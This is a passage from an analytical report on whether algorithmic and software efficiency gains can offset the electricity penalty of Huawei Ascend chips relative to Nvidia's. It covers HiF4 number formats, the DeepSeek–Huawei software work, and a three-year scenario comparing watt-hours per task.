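The average comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives half the weight to inference prices and a sixth each to three estimates of training efficiency. Its range is 1.5 to 7.5 times a year, so offsetting the 2.5-fold penalty could take 5 to 26 months.

The slowest rate, from Gundlach and colleagues, is probably far too pessimistic because it leaves out post-training and most improvements in training data. The fastest is Ho and colleagues' central estimate from 2025. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they found an even faster rate of about ninefold a year, which would offset the penalty in five months.

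The estimate for energy per task is the most closely related to electricity use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues in which energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. The paper treats this as similar to its own finding that algorithms cut inference prices about threefold a year. But 3.1-fold over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year, so energy efficiency may be improving more slowly than prices suggest.

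The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports a tenfold annual fall in energy per task. That rate would offset the energy penalty of less efficient chips in under five months, but it includes gains from better hardware, which a restricted buyer can't get.

The conversion can also be wrong because halving operations doesn't always halve electricity use. A mixture of experts, for example, needs fewer operations but more traffic between chips, which can leave the chips idle. Some ways of reducing inference compute also require more training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a developer can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. A company with few chips may not have enough computing power to do this, even if it would save electricity in the long run.

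### A fixed level and a moving rival

Suppose G is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced a laboratory's electricity use per task since some starting date. The restricted laboratory's use relative to its rival's is then

p × G(rival) / G(own)

If both laboratories adopt the same methods, their gains cancel and the ratio stays at p. A year of progress brings the restricted laboratory to where its rival was a year ago, but the rival has made the same gains since then.

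*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these two sides of progress the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both chips and algorithms improved. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Both effects apply to everyone, so the developers with the most compute still reach each new ability first.

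Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company and finally the individual, but by then the large investor's models can do much more. The example is about money spent on training, but the same reasoning applies to electricity, because a laboratory that gets 2.5 times less computing from each kilowatt-hour is in the same position as one with a smaller budget.

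The disadvantage may grow when both laboratories use the same methods, because some methods save more compute in larger models. Based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, if two laboratories used the same amount of electricity but one had 2.5 times as much compute, it would have about 3.5 times as much effective compute, measured by how much compute an older LSTM model would need to perform as well.

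Diminishing returns, however, could narrow the gap in loss between a restricted laboratory and its rival. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a similar gap, between the best models and those that a user with a fixed budget can run. Suppose that the part of the loss that developers can still remove is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.15, which is close to published scaling laws. If the rival has 2.5 times as much effective compute, the restricted laboratory's removable loss is about 15% higher, say 0.46 against 0.40. If both then improve their algorithms 100-fold, these figures fall to 0.23 and 0.20, so the gap halves even though the ratio of effective compute stays the same. It is unclear how much this would matter to users, since a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in performance on hard tasks.

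The performance effect also matters less where there is little left to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A Chinese company that wants to sort parcels or answer routine customer questions may need only the access effect. But in financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can be worth a great deal because the goal is to beat an opponent. The same is true of many uses that worry supporters of export controls, such as cyberattacks and defence against them.

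### Which savings spread

Published methods such as DeepSeek's compressed attention memory don't reduce the energy penalty, because they save electricity on Nvidia's chips as well as on Huawei's. The leading American companies publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them or another laboratory makes the same discovery. If American laboratories can use Chinese methods but keep their own methods secret, the ratio of Chinese to American electricity use for the same work could rise above 2.5 even if both sides' chips stay the same.

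Even a method that both sides use may not help them equally, because it may reduce work that one side's chips do relatively efficiently. At the level of whole systems, the Ascend 910C needs about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the same arithmetic but only 1.9 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. If a Blackwell system uses half its electricity for arithmetic and half for memory traffic, a 910C system uses 2.2 times as much electricity for the same work. A new method that halves the memory traffic would then cut Blackwell's electricity use by 25% and the 910C's by 22%, so the ratio would rise slightly, to 2.3.

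Saving memory may help Huawei more with production. Epoch AI says that algorithms that depend less on memory bandwidth would let Huawei build more chips with ordinary memory, which is easier to get than high-bandwidth memory. It adds that the same algorithms would ease Nvidia's memory shortage.

Optimisations for a particular chip spread least. Many of them are in kernels, small programs that tell the chip how to carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. Engineers usually have to rewrite kernels for another chip, so DeepSeek can publish its kernels for Ascend chips without giving Nvidia's customers much they can use directly.

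### Models and number formats designed for Ascend

Huawei's 4-bit number format, HiFloat4 (HiF4), is an example of a method that closely fits one chip. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit formats group numbers into blocks and store one scale for each block.

| Format | Numbers in a block | Bits for the shared scale | Bits per number in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 | 4.25 |
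| NVFP4 (Nvidia) | 16 | 8 | 4.5 |
| HiF4 (Huawei) | 64 | 32, in three levels | 4.5 |

HiF4's block size matches Ascend's circuits. Each processing element in the chip's matrix unit can multiply and sum 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers in one operation, and 64 is the number of values in a HiF4 block. With Nvidia's format, the same operation would involve four blocks, each with its own scale.

In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), Taghian, Peng and colleagues at Huawei tested whether developers can train models in these formats. They trained three language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and did at least 75% of the computation in 4-bit numbers. Training with HiF4 gave a loss 1.55% higher than training with full precision, without extra steps to keep training stable. MXFP4 needed three such steps, and its loss was still 1.79% higher. NVFP4 failed to train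 without an additional scale for each whole grid of numbers, and with that scale its loss was 2.00% higher.

The final differences are small, and Taghian and colleagues don't put much weight on HiF4's lead over NVFP4. For laboratories that want to copy each other's methods, the more important result is that training recipes "do not port across formats". Stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random so that errors cancel out on average, was necessary for MXFP4 but made HiF4 worse. Laboratories that use Nvidia chips and those that use HiF4 therefore couldn't simply adopt each other's recipes.

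Nobody has yet shown that HiF4 saves electricity in training. The Ascend chips in the experiments had no circuits for 4-bit formats, so the researchers simulated these formats with 16-bit arithmetic and did not measure speed or energy use. If 4-bit arithmetic ran twice as fast as 8-bit and covered 75% of the work, training time would fall by up to 37.5%. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips already have circuits for NVFP4, so Huawei would mostly be catching up. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists MXFP4 among the formats for the Ascend 950, but lists HiF4 only for a later chip.

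Choices about a model's structure transfer between chips more easily. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei's very large systems suit models with many experts, because each chip holds and runs only a few of them. The messages between experts are small, so Huawei's slower links matter less. But these models also run on Nvidia's racks. Epoch AI found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that large systems make up for Huawei's weaker chips.

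### Does Huawei's software improve with use?

Developers who have to use Ascend chips help Huawei find and fix faults in its CANN software. Epoch AI describes how this could become a feedback loop, in which better software lets the chips reach a larger share of their peak speed, which attracts more developers and lowers the energy penalty without new hardware. Huawei is trying to speed this up by publishing much of CANN's code and giving outside developers access to tens of thousands of chips.

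Several events in 2026 suggest that the loop has started, at least for inference:

- In June, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, adjusting all of its parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.
- On 30 September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the kernels it uses for matrix multiplication, attention and traffic between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful.
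- On 1 December, DeepSeek released the complete program with which it serves V4.1-Flash to users on Ascend chips, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but still struggle with training. The next big test is DeepSeek's V5. Industry sources told a Chinese newspaper that DeepSeek plans to train it on Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the training would use the Ascend 950 and could take place in 2027. DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, so a successful run would be much stronger evidence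 than any release of code.

Experts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI calls the feedback loop "nascent" and says CANN is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Shan and Patel consider the software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Both could be partly right, since DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers and only has to make its own models run well. The software may work much less well for a smaller company with a different model. A switch to Ascend also wouldn't prove that the chips had become competitive, because DeepSeek faces outside pressure to help build a fully Chinese system, according to Shan and Patel.

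None of these events shows how much electricity the new software saves. DeepSeek says its own operations have proved that Ascend chips can deliver inference "at the highest standards", according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. A better test would be to run the same model on the same Ascend chips with the old and new software and compare tokens per kilowatt-hour. SemiAnalysis did something similar for Nvidia's B200 and found that output per megawatt rose by about two-thirds in six weeks. Huawei's software therefore has to improve faster than Nvidia's to reduce the penalty.

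Software can remove only part of the penalty. In the earlier training-run example, raising the Ascend 910C's utilisation from 30% to the B200's 40%, with its chips as busy as the B200's, would cut the penalty from just over 2.6 to about 2.2. The rest comes mainly from the chips themselves.

### Two laboratories over three years

Suppose one laboratory uses Nvidia chips and needs 100 watt-hours of electricity for a typical task, while another uses Ascend chips and needs 250. Neither replaces its chips for three years. The Nvidia laboratory's algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the average rate in the first table. The Ascend laboratory's progress depends on what the two share:

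- **Everything shared:** it also improves 2.5-fold a year.
- **Rival's secrets:** the Nvidia laboratory keeps some methods to itself, so the Ascend laboratory improves only twofold a year.
- **Ascend-only savings:** the Ascend laboratory has all of its rival's methods and gains another 20% a year from software that works only on its own chips, so it improves threefold a year.

| Watt-hours per task | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Ratio to Nvidia laboratory in year 3 |
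|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia laboratory | 100 | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 1 |
| Ascend, everything shared | 250 | 100 | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Ascend, rival's secrets | 250 | 125 | 63 | 31 | 4.9 |
| Ascend, Ascend-only savings | 250 | 83 | 28 | 9.3 | 1.4 |

In all three cases, the Ascend laboratory needs less electricity per task within two years than its rival needed at the start. Its total consumption could still rise because of the rebound effect.

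The Ascend laboratory would need savings of about 36% a year that apply only to Ascend chips, on top of everything its rival discovers, to catch up completely within three years. That might be possible for a while if its software starts out poor, but such savings become harder to find as the chips approach their peak speed.

The assumption that nobody replaces any chips also favours the Ascend laboratory. If its rival switches to Rubin, which is about twice as efficient as Blackwell at ordinary speeds, the rival's electricity use in year 3 falls to 3.2 watt-hours per task. The Ascend laboratory would then use 2.9 times as much, even with its Ascend-only savings, up from 2.5 times at the start.
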